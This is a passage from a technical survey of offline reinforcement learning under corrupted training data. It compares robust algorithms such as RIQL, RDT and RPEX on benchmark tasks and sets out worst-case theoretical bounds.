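| Dataset | Lowest score with a wrong reward | Gap to 100 | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 41.0 | 59.0 | 1.7 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 48.1 | 51.9 | 1.9 |
| walker2d-medium | 72.7 | 27.3 | 3.7 |
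| hopper-medium | 91.5 | 8.5 | 11.8 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 92.4 | 7.6 | 13.2 |

Li and colleagues report an infinite estimate for hopper-expert and walker2d-expert because even the worst of the three policies matches $\hat J^*$, which makes the denominator zero. A policy that scores 0 gives an estimate of 1, so a value near 1 means the dataset offered almost no protection.

High estimates are imprecise. If $\hat J^*$ were 95 instead of 100, the estimate for hopper-medium would rise from 11.8 to 27, while the one for halfcheetah-medium-expert would barely change. The difference between 11.8 and 13.2 in the table is therefore not meaningful, but the difference between 1.7 and 11.8 is.

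The estimate also depends on the algorithm. On walker2d-medium, CQL's lowest score with a wrong reward is 1.2, which gives the dataset an estimate of 1.0, compared with 3.7 using ATAC. CQL's estimate is low more because its training is unstable without the recorded falls than because the data lacks bias.

The control can show whether a high score depended on the reward labels, as ATAC's did on hopper-medium-replay but not on hopper-medium. A BC baseline is still necessary because the control doesn't separate the effect of pessimism from that of plain imitation. The control also doesn't test robustness to altered states, actions or next states, since it leaves them all correct.

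Applying the control to corruption tests can change how we interpret their results. After Yang and colleagues negated 30% of the rewards in hopper-medium-replay, DT scored 68.6. When Li and colleagues made every reward in that dataset wrong, DT scored between 60.7 and 68.8. The comparison is rough, because the two groups trained DT differently and Li and colleagues removed the recorded falls. But it suggests that the 70% of rewards that were still correct may have contributed little to DT's score of 68.6. A run with zero rewards, using the same code and data, would show how much they contributed.

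### Choosing the settings

Tuning on the true score is a problem here, as it was in the wrong-reward experiments. RIQL has three main settings: the number of $Q$-networks, how low an estimate to take from them, and the point at which its loss function starts to limit large errors. Yang and colleagues searched 24 combinations and list a separate choice for each robot and attacked element, with another set for the adversarial attacks. They describe no separate validation test, so they probably chose the settings using the same scores they report. IQL's two main settings, by contrast, were the same in every experiment.

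Picking the best of many noisy results inflates the score. Suppose all 24 combinations of RIQL's settings were equally good and each measured score had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of the 24 would score about 10 points too high on average. The settings do affect performance, so this figure is not an estimate of the actual inflation. Retraining the chosen combination with new seeds would remove most of the inflation.

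Choosing settings by attacked element also assumes that the user knows which element is corrupted, and someone with a suspicious dataset often doesn't. For random corruption on halfcheetah, RIQL's loss threshold is set to 0.1 when the states are corrupted and 3.0 when the rewards or next states are.

Xu and colleagues reduce tuning by using the same RDT settings for a whole group of tasks, and almost the same ones for random and adversarial attacks. But RDT still benefits from being set up for the attacked element. One of its protections replaces suspicious records with the model's own predictions during training. In the single-element tests, this protection corrects actions only when actions are corrupted and rewards only when rewards are corrupted, so RDT never has to detect which of the two was attacked.

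A stricter procedure would fix one set of settings using some tasks and attacks, then test it on others. Mixed corruption is a natural choice for that final test because the settings can't be specialised for one kind of error. If each of the four elements is altered independently in 20% of the records, only 41% remain fully correct. Yang and colleagues found one combination of settings that was at or near the best on both hopper and walker2d under mixed corruption, so a fixed default seems feasible for RIQL.

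The length of training can matter as much as the settings. With 30% of the actions randomly altered in the full hopper data, RIQL scores 90.6 in the original paper but 59.6 in the comparison by Xu and colleagues, which used a third as many updates. Xu and colleagues suggest that RIQL may need longer training on the full dataset, so DT's 2-point lead on that data is hard to interpret.

### Testing in a clean environment

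Both protocols train a policy on corrupted data and then run it in an unaltered simulator. This is the right test if the errors arose when someone stored or labelled the data, because the robot's sensors will still work correctly in use. The test is too easy if the errors came from a sensor that is still on the robot.

Xu and colleagues therefore add a test in which both the training data and the policy's observations contain errors. One version adds random noise to each observation. Another tries 50 disturbances and uses the one that most changes the action of a separate, pretrained IQL policy. On the kitchen and robot-hand tasks, DT and RIQL lost much of their performance as the disturbances grew, while RDT stayed fairly stable. RORL, an algorithm designed to tolerate disturbed observations, failed on these tasks because it could not handle the corrupted training data. As before, the second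 version selects disturbances by their effect on a stand-in policy rather than the policy being tested, so it doesn't show the worst case.

A clean test can also miss a fault deliberately planted in the data. *BAFFLE* (Gong et al., 2022) showed that altered offline datasets can produce agents that perform well on normal observations but much worse when the observations contain a particular pattern. All nine offline RL algorithms tested were vulnerable.

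More test episodes would help to find an ordinary weakness that shows up by chance in one episode out of 100, but not a weakness triggered by a pattern that never occurs in the test environment. A high score in a clean simulator is therefore evidence about the situations the simulator produces, but it can't establish that nobody has tampered with the data. Testing on a wide range of unusual inputs may reveal some hidden faults, but there are too many possible inputs to try them all. Checking where the data came from and who could have changed it addresses the problem more directly.

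### What to measure

Yang and colleagues report both the average score and the average percentage lost relative to clean data. The percentage alone is misleading. Under random corruption, BC and EDAC have almost identical average scores, at 23.7 and 23.5, but BC looks far more robust by percentage because it loses 0.4% and EDAC loses 68.5%. EDAC's loss is larger because its average score on clean data is about 75.

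BC's average loss under adversarial corruption is only 13.4%, partly because half of its results come from attacks on rewards and next states, which it never uses. Under the action attack alone, its average score drops by about half, from about 24 to 12.

The score on corrupted data shows how useful the policy is, and the drop from the clean score shows how much the corruption reduced performance. Readers need both, along with BC's score on the same data. The best score in a comparison can still be poor. With altered states and 10% of the halfcheetah data, CQL scored highest at 9.7 and RDT was second at 8.3, but neither produced a competent runner.

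Average return can also hide rare failures. Ten episodes that each score 91 have the same average as nine that score 100 and one that scores 10, but the robot may have fallen almost at once in the episode that scored 10. Reporting the share of episodes that end in a fall and the scores of the worst episodes would distinguish the two sets. For tasks with hazards that don't end the episode, the test also needs a separate measure of safety violations.

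Ten episodes per policy are too few to detect rare failures. If a policy completes all ten without falling, its true fall rate could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence, assuming independent episodes). If there are no falls in the 40 episodes pooled from all four seeds, the limit drops to about 7%, but it applies to the average fall rate of the four policies, and a user would normally deploy only one.

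Scores can vary widely between seeds. On hopper-medium-expert data with randomly altered states, IQL averages 23.2 with a reported spread of 33.6. An average like this can come from one good policy and three that barely work. The four individual scores would be more informative than their mean, especially for someone who can't test in a simulator and has to pick one policy without knowing whether it is a good one.

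## Which kinds of corruption break which algorithms?

Altering states or next states ruins most of the offline RL algorithms that learn a value function. Altering the same share of actions or rewards usually harms them less, but there are large exceptions, and no algorithm does best against every kind of corruption.

The table shows how seven algorithms performed when Yang and colleagues altered 30% of the medium-replay records. Each of the first four columns gives the average score across hopper, walker2d and halfcheetah with random errors in one element. The last two give the average drop in score relative to clean data across all four elements.

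| Algorithm | State | Action | Reward | Next state | Loss, random | Loss, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 21.5 | 25.7 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 0.4% | 13.4% |
| EDAC | 1.0 | 77.1 | 15.2 | 0.7 | 68.5% | 71.2% |
| MSG | 2.1 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 7.2 | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| CQL | 23.7 | 50.8 | 57.6 | 9.9 | 42.3% | 66.8% |
| IQL | 33.5 | 63.3 | 59.1 | 18.6 | 31.2% | 46.0% |
| DT | 51.1 | 20.7 | 60.9 | 51.1 | not reported | not reported |
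| Robust IQL (RIQL) | 39.4 | 72.7 | 70.5 | 57.6 | 17.0% | 22.0% |

BC loses little to corruption because its scores are low to begin with. Under random errors it averages only 23.7, with mediocre scores for every kind of corruption. EDAC has almost the same average, but it scores higher than any other algorithm when the actions are noisy and hardly better than a random policy when the states or next states are wrong.

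EDAC's tolerance of noisy actions depends heavily on the size of the errors and on the dataset. On the hopper it scores 100.8 with errors of up to one standard deviation, but 31.9 when the errors can be twice as large. On medium-expert hopper data it scores 23.5 even with the smaller errors.

Better data reduces some of the damage. When trained with false next states, IQL scores 100.3 on walker2d and 69.7 on hopper with medium-expert data, compared with 17.7 and 1.3 with medium-replay data. EDAC scores below 6 on both robots even with medium-expert data.

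DT's low score with noisy actions may come from the implementation. When Xu and colleagues ran DT on the same three full datasets with the same corruption rate and scale, it averaged 52.4, compared with 20.7 in the table. They used a network of three Transformer blocks that reads 20 steps of history, after finding that larger networks performed better. This gap is wider than most of the gaps between algorithms, so we can't tell from the table how well DT handles noisy actions.

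### How false next states distort the value targets

IQL computes a target $r + \gamma V(s')$ for each record and trains $Q$ to match it. If someone alters $s'$, the target depends on the value of a posture that the robot didn't reach.

Suppose a hopper earns about 3 points per step, with $\gamma = 0.99$. A stable upright posture then has a value of about 300, and a posture just before a fall has a value of almost zero. A false next state can therefore shift the target by hundreds of points, while a false reward shifts it only by the error in the reward, which is at most about 33 points for this hopper in the random attack.

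False next states also remove a protection that offline RL normally has. With clean data, training evaluates values only at states in the dataset. In this test, an altered next state usually doesn't match any state on which IQL trains $V$, so the network has to extrapolate. This part of the explanation is an inference, because the experiments measured the targets but not the network's errors on altered postures.

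To examine the targets, Yang and colleagues collected 2,048 of them after training IQL on the hopper. Corrupting the rewards barely changed the shape of their distribution. Corrupting the next states made it heavy-tailed, which means that extreme values were much more common than in a normal distribution. The measure they used is kurtosis,

$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{X-\bar X}{\sigma}\right)^4\right],$$

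where $\bar X$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The fourth power makes the measure very sensitive to a few extreme targets.

IQL fits $Q$ with a squared error, which is also sensitive to extreme values. Suppose ten similar records should all have a target of 100, but a false next state gives one of them a target of −900. The squared error is smallest at the mean, so this one record lowers the estimate from 100 to 0.

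Datasets with heavier tails generally led to lower returns. This correlation alone doesn't show that heavy tails are the cause, but replacing the squared error with a loss designed for heavy tails clearly improved IQL's returns under dynamics corruption, which makes the heavy-tail explanation much more convincing.

### How the lower of two estimates can run away

IQL's usual implementation trains two $Q$-networks and uses the lower estimate, a common guard against overestimation. Yang and colleagues found that a version with only one network did worse under most kinds of corruption, but better when the next states were false. With two networks and false next states, the average value estimate on the hopper task kept falling during training and the policy failed.

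The estimates keep falling because the lower one goes into $V$, and $V$ goes into the targets for both networks. The next comparison then picks the lower of two estimates that are already too low.

A simplified calculation shows when this process has no limit. Suppose the two estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. The lower one is then too low by $0.56\sigma$ on average. If $\sigma$ stays constant, the accumulated error levels off at $0.56\sigma/(1-\gamma)$, or $56\sigma$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. But false next states could make the networks disagree more as their values become more extreme. If $\sigma$ is a fraction $k$ of the accumulated error $b$, one round of updates gives

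$$b_{\text{new}} = (\gamma + 0.56k)\,b .$$

The error then grows without limit once $k$ exceeds about 1.8%. The calculation ignores the extra weight IQL gives to the better recorded actions, which raises values somewhat.

EDAC and MSG also rely on low estimates from an ensemble, so the same process may explain their low scores with false next states, though Yang and colleagues demonstrated it only for IQL.

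### How Robust IQL responds

RIQL makes three changes to IQL. The simplest is to normalise the observations. RIQL subtracts the mean from each number in the state and divides by the standard deviation, calculating both statistics from the states and next states together. Earlier work had found little benefit from this on clean data, but normalising improved IQL in most of the corrupted settings.

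The second change replaces the squared error with the Huber loss, which treats small and large errors differently:

$$\ell_\delta(x) = \begin{cases} x^2/(2\delta) & \text{if } |x| \le \delta,\\ |x| - \delta/2 & \text{if } |x| > \delta. \end{cases}$$

Beyond the threshold $\delta$, a larger error has no more influence on the estimate. In the example with nine targets of 100 and one of −900, the best estimate is 99.9 at $\delta = 1$, compared with 0 under squared error.

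Yang and colleagues prove that, for a suitable threshold, Huber regression approaches the correct target as the dataset grows, even if the noise has infinite variance. The proof assumes that the noise averages to zero. The adversarial attack on next states violates this assumption because it pushes values down. RIQL still averages 54.0 against this attack.

By the formula above, a small $\delta$ makes RIQL's loss resemble an absolute error, which resists outliers. But the paper's discussion of its settings says that a small $\delta$ brings the loss closer to a squared error. Anyone reusing those settings would need to check the code to see what $\delta$ means.

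The third change replaces the lower of two estimates with a quantile of three or five estimates. With five networks, the 0.25 quantile is the second-lowest estimate, the 0.5 quantile is the median, and the 0.1 quantile that RIQL uses is 40% of the way from the lowest estimate to the second lowest. A low quantile still penalises disagreement between the networks, but a single very low estimate has less influence.

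RIQL penalises uncertain records inside the dataset, whereas the pessimism of ensemble methods usually applies to actions missing from the data. Yang and colleagues found larger penalties on the altered records than on the clean ones. By lowering a record's value, the penalty also reduces its weight in the policy update.

Removing any one of normalisation, the Huber loss or the quantiles lowered the score on walker2d and hopper when 20% of each element (states, actions, rewards and next states) was corrupted independently. Removing the Huber loss lowered it most. When only one element was corrupted at a time, normalisation helped against all four kinds of corruption. The quantiles helped more with false states and actions, while the Huber loss helped more with false rewards and next states.

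They also tested variants of the original IQL, this time with 10% of each element corrupted. One variant kept IQL's method of learning values but trained the policy to maximise $Q$ directly instead of using weighted imitation of recorded actions. Its score dropped almost to zero, well below BC's. Removing IQL's asymmetric value fitting while keeping the weighted imitation did much less harm. IQL's resilience therefore seems to come mainly from how it learns its policy.

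RIQL gains only about 6 points over IQL when the states contain random errors. Yang and colleagues attribute this small gain to the difference between the corrupted states in training and the correct states in testing. Doubling the scale of the adversarial attack on actions cuts RIQL's walker2d score from 66.1 to 7.9. Under milder corruption on the AntMaze tasks, which reward only reaching the goal, RIQL averages 34.5 and IQL 19.4, while BC, DT and EDAC all score zero.

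### Why wrong rewards can do less harm than false records

Li and colleagues made every reward wrong and still obtained good policies, whereas in another study, corrupting 30% of the records ruined several algorithms' performance. The most likely explanation is that the survival instinct keeps a policy within the data support, which wrong rewards leave intact. False states, actions and next states change the support that the algorithm infers from the data. Neither study tested this explanation directly, but it fits most of the results.

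A corrupted action can make a violent torque look like the cause of an upright posture. Because the torque is then in the dataset, pessimism does not penalise it. A corrupted state causes a similar mismatch by pairing the right action with the wrong posture.

False next states interfere with the way pessimism carries warnings backwards. In the earlier example of a robot that can walk or fall, the discount factor was 0.9 and the value floor −20. With a reward of −1 per step, walking was worth −10 and falling −18, so the robot kept walking. Now suppose 30% of the walking records have false next states, and the critic values these unfamiliar postures at the floor. The value of walking becomes

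$$V = -1 + 0.9\,\big(0.7V + 0.3 \times (-20)\big) \approx -17.3 .$$

The robot still walks, but its margin has shrunk from 8 points to 0.7. It would fall if the corruption rate exceeded about 44%. With the correct reward of +1 and 30% false next states, walking would be worth −11.9, so the reward labels would matter much less. This suggests that two kinds of corruption could be dangerous together even if each is harmless alone.

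The noisy-action results don't fit a simple version of this account. Random action noise puts many false state-action pairs into the data, yet EDAC scores 100.8 on the hopper. One possible reason is that the errors are symmetric. The torques recorded with good outcomes are then centred on the real torque, and the centre may still have the highest estimated value. The adversarial attack pushes torques in a harmful direction, and EDAC scores only 25.7 under it. But symmetry can't be the whole reason, because EDAC scores poorly with the same kind of random noise on medium-expert data.

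The studies also differ in the size of their reward errors. Li and colleagues used random rewards between 0 and 1, while Yang and colleagues, and later Xu and colleagues, enlarged the noise 30-fold because small errors did little harm.

Even these large errors don't change which behaviour looks best on average. If 30% of the labels are random with a mean of zero, the labels for a true reward of 3 average 2.1, with a standard deviation of about 9.6. Under the adversarial attack, which reverses the sign in 30% of the records, they average 1.2, with a standard deviation of only about 2.7. An algorithm therefore needs about four times as many similar records under the random noise as under the attack to detect the signal equally well.

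This may be why EDAC scores 4.3 on walker2d with random reward errors and 57.3 with adversarial ones. The second score is uncertain, with a spread of 33.2 between seeds. But IQL, CQL and RIQL also score about the same or slightly better on walker2d under the adversarial attack, so reversing rewards at random is a weak attack there.

The two studies also tested different sets of algorithms. ATAC and PSPI provide the best evidence for the survival instinct, but Yang and colleagues didn't train them on corrupted data. Li and colleagues didn't train EDAC or MSG on wrong rewards. Only BC, CQL, IQL and DT appear in both studies, and CQL is the only one of the four with explicit pessimism. It is a poor test of the theory because it collapses when the data has no recorded falls.

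A direct test would be to train ATAC and PSPI on data with 30% false next states, once with true rewards and once with wrong ones. If the explanation is right, false next states should reduce the protection against wrong rewards. Measuring how often each policy enters postures absent from the clean data would also help, since a low score alone doesn't show that a policy has left the original support.

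### Learning from whole trajectories

The Robust Decision Transformer (RDT) avoids the runaway value estimates because it doesn't learn a value function. Like the original Decision Transformer (DT), it reads a sequence of past steps. Yang and colleagues attribute DT's good results with corrupted states to this sequence, since the surrounding states reduce the damage from a single false one.

Xu and colleagues added three defences to DT, and also trained it to predict rewards:

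- **Embedding dropout** randomly removes 10% to 20% of the numbers in the network's internal representation of each input, so that the network relies less on any one of them.
- **Gaussian weighting** multiplies each record's loss by $e^{-\beta\delta^2}$, where $\delta$ is the prediction error. At $\beta = 1$, a record with an error of 0.5 keeps 78% of its weight, while one with an error of 2 keeps only 2%.
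- **Iterative correction** starts halfway through training. It replaces recorded actions or rewards with the model's own predictions when the two differ by far more than usual.

When the third method began correcting actions, 80% to 90% of those it had flagged were corrupted. The rest were correct, and the method would overwrite them too. It could be especially likely to overwrite unusual but valuable actions, although the experiments didn't examine which correct actions it replaced.

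The main tests used small datasets. The table gives average scores with random errors in 30% of the states, actions or rewards.

| Tasks | BC | RIQL | DT | RDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, walker2d and halfcheetah, 10% of medium-replay | 9.1 | 13.7 | 21.2 | 28.0 |
| Kitchen tasks, full data | 25.3 | 35.4 | 33.6 | 47.3 |
| Robot hand, 1% of expert data | 58.9 | 38.9 | 80.6 | 98.2 |
| All tasks | 31.1 | 29.3 | 45.1 | 57.8 |

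RDT scores highest in all three groups, but the overall average depends heavily on the robot hand, where the data come from experts and even BC scores 58.9. None of the methods does well on the three running and hopping robots. RDT improves most on DT when the actions contain adversarial errors, averaging 45.3 across all tasks compared with DT's 22.1.

Removing RDT's defences one at a time showed that each helped, and that Gaussian weighting generally helped most. The Transformer also matters, since giving RIQL's policy the same kind of network improved it considerably, especially on the robot hand. RIQL still did not outperform RDT.

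RIQL does better with more data. On the full medium-replay datasets, it averages 57.8 with noisy actions and 60.4 with noisy rewards, slightly ahead of RDT's 54.0 and 59.0, even though Xu and colleagues may have stopped training RIQL too early. RDT has a higher overall average, 53.3 against 47.0, only because it scores 46.9 with corrupted states, compared with RIQL's 22.7.

RDT doesn't repair the states. In the kitchen tasks, a state has 60 numbers and an action only 9, so states are much harder to predict. When Xu and colleagues trained DT to predict them, its scores fell on the kitchen and robot-hand tasks.

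### When corruption continues online

New experience normally corrects an offline learner's mistakes, but it helps less if the new records are corrupted too. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, trained policies on data with 30% corruption and then continued training them in the simulator. The simulator worked correctly, but the program corrupted half of the new trajectories when it stored them.

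One study found that corruption makes both the value targets and the policy heavy-tailed, so the policy gives small but uncontrolled probabilities to bad actions. This does little harm in an offline test that always uses the most likely action, but online training explores by drawing actions at random from the policy, which can select the bad ones. RIQL's policy had heavier tails than IQL's, so although RIQL's values are more stable, it may explore less well.

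Their method, RPEX, builds on policy expansion (PEX), which freezes the offline policy and trains a second policy alongside it. Each policy proposes an action, and the program usually picks the one with the higher estimated value. RPEX also makes the program less likely to pick actions with below-average values, especially those the policy rarely chooses. The table gives average scores over the three robots and four kinds of random corruption.

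| Online method | Starting from IQL (44.5) | Starting from RIQL (58.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the same algorithm | 50.3 | 54.9 |
| PEX | 53.5 | 66.6 |
| RPEX | 59.1 | 75.2 |

Continuing to train RIQL online made it worse on average. With corrupted states, its hopper score fell from 78.3 to 29.2, but only to 73.1 with RPEX. RPEX also finished slightly below its starting score on walker2d with corrupted states.

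Making more updates per online trajectory helped with corrupted actions but slightly reduced performance overall. He and colleagues suggest that the extra updates help average out errors in the actions, because IQL learns its policy by a form of imitation.

### Changing the optimiser or repairing the data

Corrupted states remain difficult for both IQL and RIQL. In *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Xu and Chen (2025) tried to address this without changing either algorithm's loss function. They suspected that corrupted data lead training to "sharp" solutions, where a small change in the network's weights greatly increases the loss.

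Sharpness-aware minimisation is designed to find flatter solutions. At each step, it moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Xu and Chen applied it only to the network for $V$, because applying it to the policy or $Q$-networks alone lowered scores in their preliminary test.

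The experiments used medium-replay data with 30% corruption, either in the states alone or in a mixture of states, actions and rewards. The averages below cover both settings and all three robots.

| Algorithm | Random, standard | Random, sharpness-aware | Adversarial, standard | Adversarial, sharpness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 34.5 | 44.4 | 22.5 | 36.0 |
| RIQL | 34.0 | 39.5 | 38.2 | 40.1 |

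The score fell in four of the 24 comparisons, all of them with RIQL, although Xu and Chen describe the improvement as consistent. The largest drop was from 60.4 to 49.8, on the hopper with mixed adversarial corruption. IQL improved in every comparison, but one score accounts for nearly half of its average gain under adversarial corruption. That score rose from 16.3 to 55.3, with a standard deviation of 27.9 over only three seeds.

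The proposed cause also remains uncertain after these experiments. Xu and Chen's visualisation shows a smoother surface of returns around the trained policy, but only for IQL on halfcheetah with random errors in the states. They chose $\rho$ separately for each algorithm, robot and type of attack. None of their tests corrupted the next states independently, so we don't know from this work whether flatter solutions would help with the heavy-tailed targets that RIQL was designed to handle.

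In these tests, the standard versions of IQL and RIQL have almost the same average under random corruption. This fits the earlier ablation, because RIQL's most important change, the Huber loss, helps less with corrupted states than with false next states.

Other methods try to deal with the bad records directly. Uncertainty-weighted MSG gives less weight to records on which its $Q$-networks disagree. In Yang and colleagues' tests, this weighting doubled MSG's average under random corruption from 17.0 to 34.0, still far below RIQL's 60.0. According to Xu and Chen, TRACER, a Bayesian method from 2024, identifies records that are inconsistent with the rest of the data. ADG, from 2025, uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise, to recover a cleaner dataset before RL training.

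Xu and Chen point out that methods based on uncertainty or inconsistency fail if the corrupted records don't stand out. A miscalibrated sensor, for example, could produce records that are wrong but consistent with one another. Recovering the data first also adds a resource-intensive processing step, and the quality of the recovered data limits how good the policy can be.

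## What can be guaranteed against a worst-case adversary?

If an adversary can alter even a small share of the records, no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy in a large problem, however much data it has. More limited results show how fast the loss grows with the amount of corruption, or that a particular policy would change little if someone tampered with a few recordings. Most of these bounds are too loose to explain the results of experiments with 30% corruption.

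### A gap that more data can't close

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies an adversary who inspects a clean dataset of $N$ records and replaces any $\epsilon N$ of them with arbitrary ones. This adversary is stronger than the attacks in the experiments, which altered records chosen at random.

Their theory covers linear MDPs, in which $d$ known features describe each state-action pair, and rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. Problems with few states and actions are a special case, with one feature for each pair. For episodes of $H$ steps with average rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the worst-case loss compared with the optimal policy is at least of order $dH\epsilon$.

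The proof constructs two worlds that the learner can't tell apart. Suppose there are 100 state-action pairs, so the rarest accounts for at most about 1% of the data, and the adversary can alter 0.5% of the records. In world A, one familiar pair gives an average reward of 0.25 per step and every other pair gives zero. World B is the same, except that the rarest pair gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and zero otherwise, for an average of 0.5.

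In world B, the adversary changes every 1 recorded for the rarest pair to 0. This alters about 0.5% of the records, which is within the budget, and makes the data look as if they came from world A. A learner that chooses the familiar pair loses 0.25 per step in world B, and one that chooses the rare pair loses 0.25 per step in world A. One that splits its time evenly between the two pairs loses 0.125 per step in either world. More data don't help, because the adversary's budget grows with the dataset.

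The attack can go over budget because of chance variation in the data, but the proof shows that it works at least one time in four. The attack changes only rewards, and the adversary needs to know only how often each pair tends to appear. The bound also holds if the learner chooses how to collect the data, as long as the learner doesn't know the true MDP in advance.

In ordinary supervised learning, robust methods can keep the error from growing with the number of features, $d$. Zhang and colleagues explain that offline RL is harder because the learner has to estimate a separate average for each state-action pair. The adversary can concentrate all the corruption on one pair and raise that pair's corruption rate from $\epsilon$ to about $d\epsilon$. They conclude that robustness is impossible in the worst case once $d$ reaches $1/\epsilon$, which takes only four features at a corruption rate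 of 30%.

### Why wrong rewards can still be harmless

Li and colleagues made every reward wrong, and their Theorem 1 still guarantees a good policy under certain conditions. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because Theorem 1 assumes the dataset suits the task. However the data is collected, the lower bound applies to the worst task for that data.

The two-world example violates the assumptions of Theorem 1. If the rare pair is in the data, a policy that stays within the support can earn anywhere from zero to the best possible return, so the dataset has no useful positive bias. If the rare pair is missing, the optimal policy in world B lies outside the support, and the coverage assumption fails.

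Theorem 1 also covers only wrong rewards, but the adversary in Zhang and colleagues' model can replace states, actions and next states as well.

### Robust value iteration

Zhang and colleagues also propose an algorithm, a robust form of least-squares value iteration. It divides the data into one part for each time step and works backwards from the last step:

1. For each record, it adds the reward to the estimated value of the next state.
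2. It fits these targets with a linear regression method that tolerates a share of bad points.
3. If coverage is incomplete, it subtracts a penalty for uncertainty.
4. It chooses the action with the highest remaining value and passes that value back to the previous step.

With full coverage, the algorithm needs no penalty. Let $\xi$ measure how well the data cover the least-covered direction in feature space. When the reward noise is small, the loss approaches a limit of order $H^3\epsilon/\xi$ as the dataset grows. Since $\xi$ can't exceed $1/d$, this limit is at best about $H^3d\epsilon$, which matches the lower bound except for the power of $H$. The algorithm can run without the value of $\epsilon$ as long as its regression method can.

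Without full coverage, the penalty has to account for records the adversary might have altered. When there are few states and actions, the penalty is roughly $H\sqrt{\epsilon/\nu(s,a)}$, where $\epsilon$ is the fraction of records the adversary can alter and $\nu(s,a)$ is the fraction of the data that contains the state-action pair $(s,a)$. If the adversary can alter 1% of the records, a pair that makes up 25% of the data has a penalty of $0.2H$. A pair that makes up 1% has a penalty of $H$, which is as large as the highest return it could produce. With enough data, the loss compared with any covered policy is at most of order $H^2d\sqrt{\kappa\epsilon}$, where $\kappa$ measures how poorly the data cover that policy.

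### Why the learner must know the corruption rate

The penalty depends on $\epsilon$, so the algorithm must know $\epsilon$. Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this requirement without full coverage. Their argument uses a choice between two slot machines. Suppose 10% of the records come from machine 1, which pays 0.75 on average, and the rest come from machine 2, which pays 0.5 on average.

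If the data are clean, machine 1 is better. But if an adversary altered 5% of all records, machine 1's true average could be 0.25, with half of its records changed from 0 to 1. The data are the same in both cases, so an algorithm that always finds the best machine given enough clean data must choose machine 1 in both, and it loses 0.25 per play if the data are corrupted. If only 5% of the records come from machine 1, the adversary can rewrite all of them and raise the loss to 0.5.

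A learner that knows the adversary could have altered 5% of the data can penalise machine 1 and choose machine 2. It may miss the better machine when the data are clean, but the guarantee allows this because the data cover machine 1 poorly. An online learner could play machine 1 more often to find out its true average.

Someone who suspects that a dataset is corrupted therefore has to assume a corruption rate. If the assumed rate is too low, the guarantee does not apply. If it is too high, the algorithm may reject good options that are rare.

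### Giving less weight to unusual records

In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023) measure corruption by adding up how far it shifts each record's expected learning target. This total, $\zeta$, reflects the size of each error, whereas a count of altered records treats tiny and huge errors alike. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. If 1,000 records have targets that are each off by 0.02, they add 20 to $\zeta$, as much as 20 records whose targets are each off by 1.

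This adversary changes rewards and transitions during data collection, so one false transition can alter the rest of a trajectory. The total corruption includes only steps at which the reward or transition departs from the environment's true rules. If a false transition puts a robot in a posture it would not otherwise have reached, and the robot then moves normally, the later steps add nothing to the total.

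Their algorithm divides each record's squared error by

$$\sigma_i^2 = \max\left(1, \frac{u_i}{\alpha}\right),$$

where $u_i$ measures how little the rest of the data resembles the record's state and action, and $\alpha$ is a setting. For a short list of states and actions, $u_i$ starts at about $1/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a pair with 100 records keeps its full weight, while the records of a pair with four start with a divisor of 5. Reducing their weight makes the pair even more uncertain, so the algorithm recalculates. The divisor rises to about 11 and then 17, and the process stops once no divisor more than doubles in a round.

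The method gives less weight to records with few similar ones, because there is less data to counteract an error in them. The weights don't depend on whether a reward or next state looks wrong, so the method doesn't detect corruption.

For $n$ trajectories, the loss is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{\frac{\ln \mathcal{N}}{Cn}} + \frac{\zeta}{Cn},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. $\mathcal{N}$ measures the size of the class of functions that the algorithm can learn, and $C$ measures how thoroughly the data explore the problem. The first term is the ordinary error from limited data, and corruption adds the second. If the total corruption stays fixed while the dataset grows, the second term disappears. If it grows in proportion to the dataset, the second term stays the same.

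In a linear problem with good coverage, the second term is about $d\zeta/n$. Ignoring constants, with 10 features, 10,000 trajectories and $\zeta = 100$, it is about 0.1 on a scale where the best possible return is 1. The earlier bound by Zhang and colleagues, which Ye and colleagues express as $d\sqrt{\zeta/n}$, is 1 in this case and so guarantees nothing. The new bound also guarantees nothing at $\zeta = 3{,}000$, where the term is 3. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on the $d\zeta/n$ scaling in the worst case.

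The theorem requires the learner to know $\zeta$, because the right $\alpha$ is proportional to $1/\zeta$. When $\zeta$ is unknown, Ye and colleagues suggest setting $\alpha$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which works as long as $\zeta$ is no larger than about $\sqrt{n}$. They tuned $\alpha$ for the practical version of their method, uncertainty-weighted MSG, which uses approximations that the theorem doesn't cover.

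### What the bound for IQL shows

Yang and colleagues prove a bound that compares IQL trained on corrupted data with IQL trained on clean data, so it doesn't show how close either policy is to the optimum:

$$V^{\text{clean}} - V^{\text{corrupted}} \le \frac{\sqrt{2M}R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\big(\sqrt{\epsilon_1}+\sqrt{\epsilon_2}\big) + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}} .$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $M$ measures how well the two datasets cover the policies that IQL tries to imitate. The errors $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ come from imperfect imitation and usually shrink with more data. Here $\zeta$ has a different definition. For each record, it adds twice the largest shift in the learning target to the logarithm of a ratio measuring how much corruption changed the action frequencies in the record's state.

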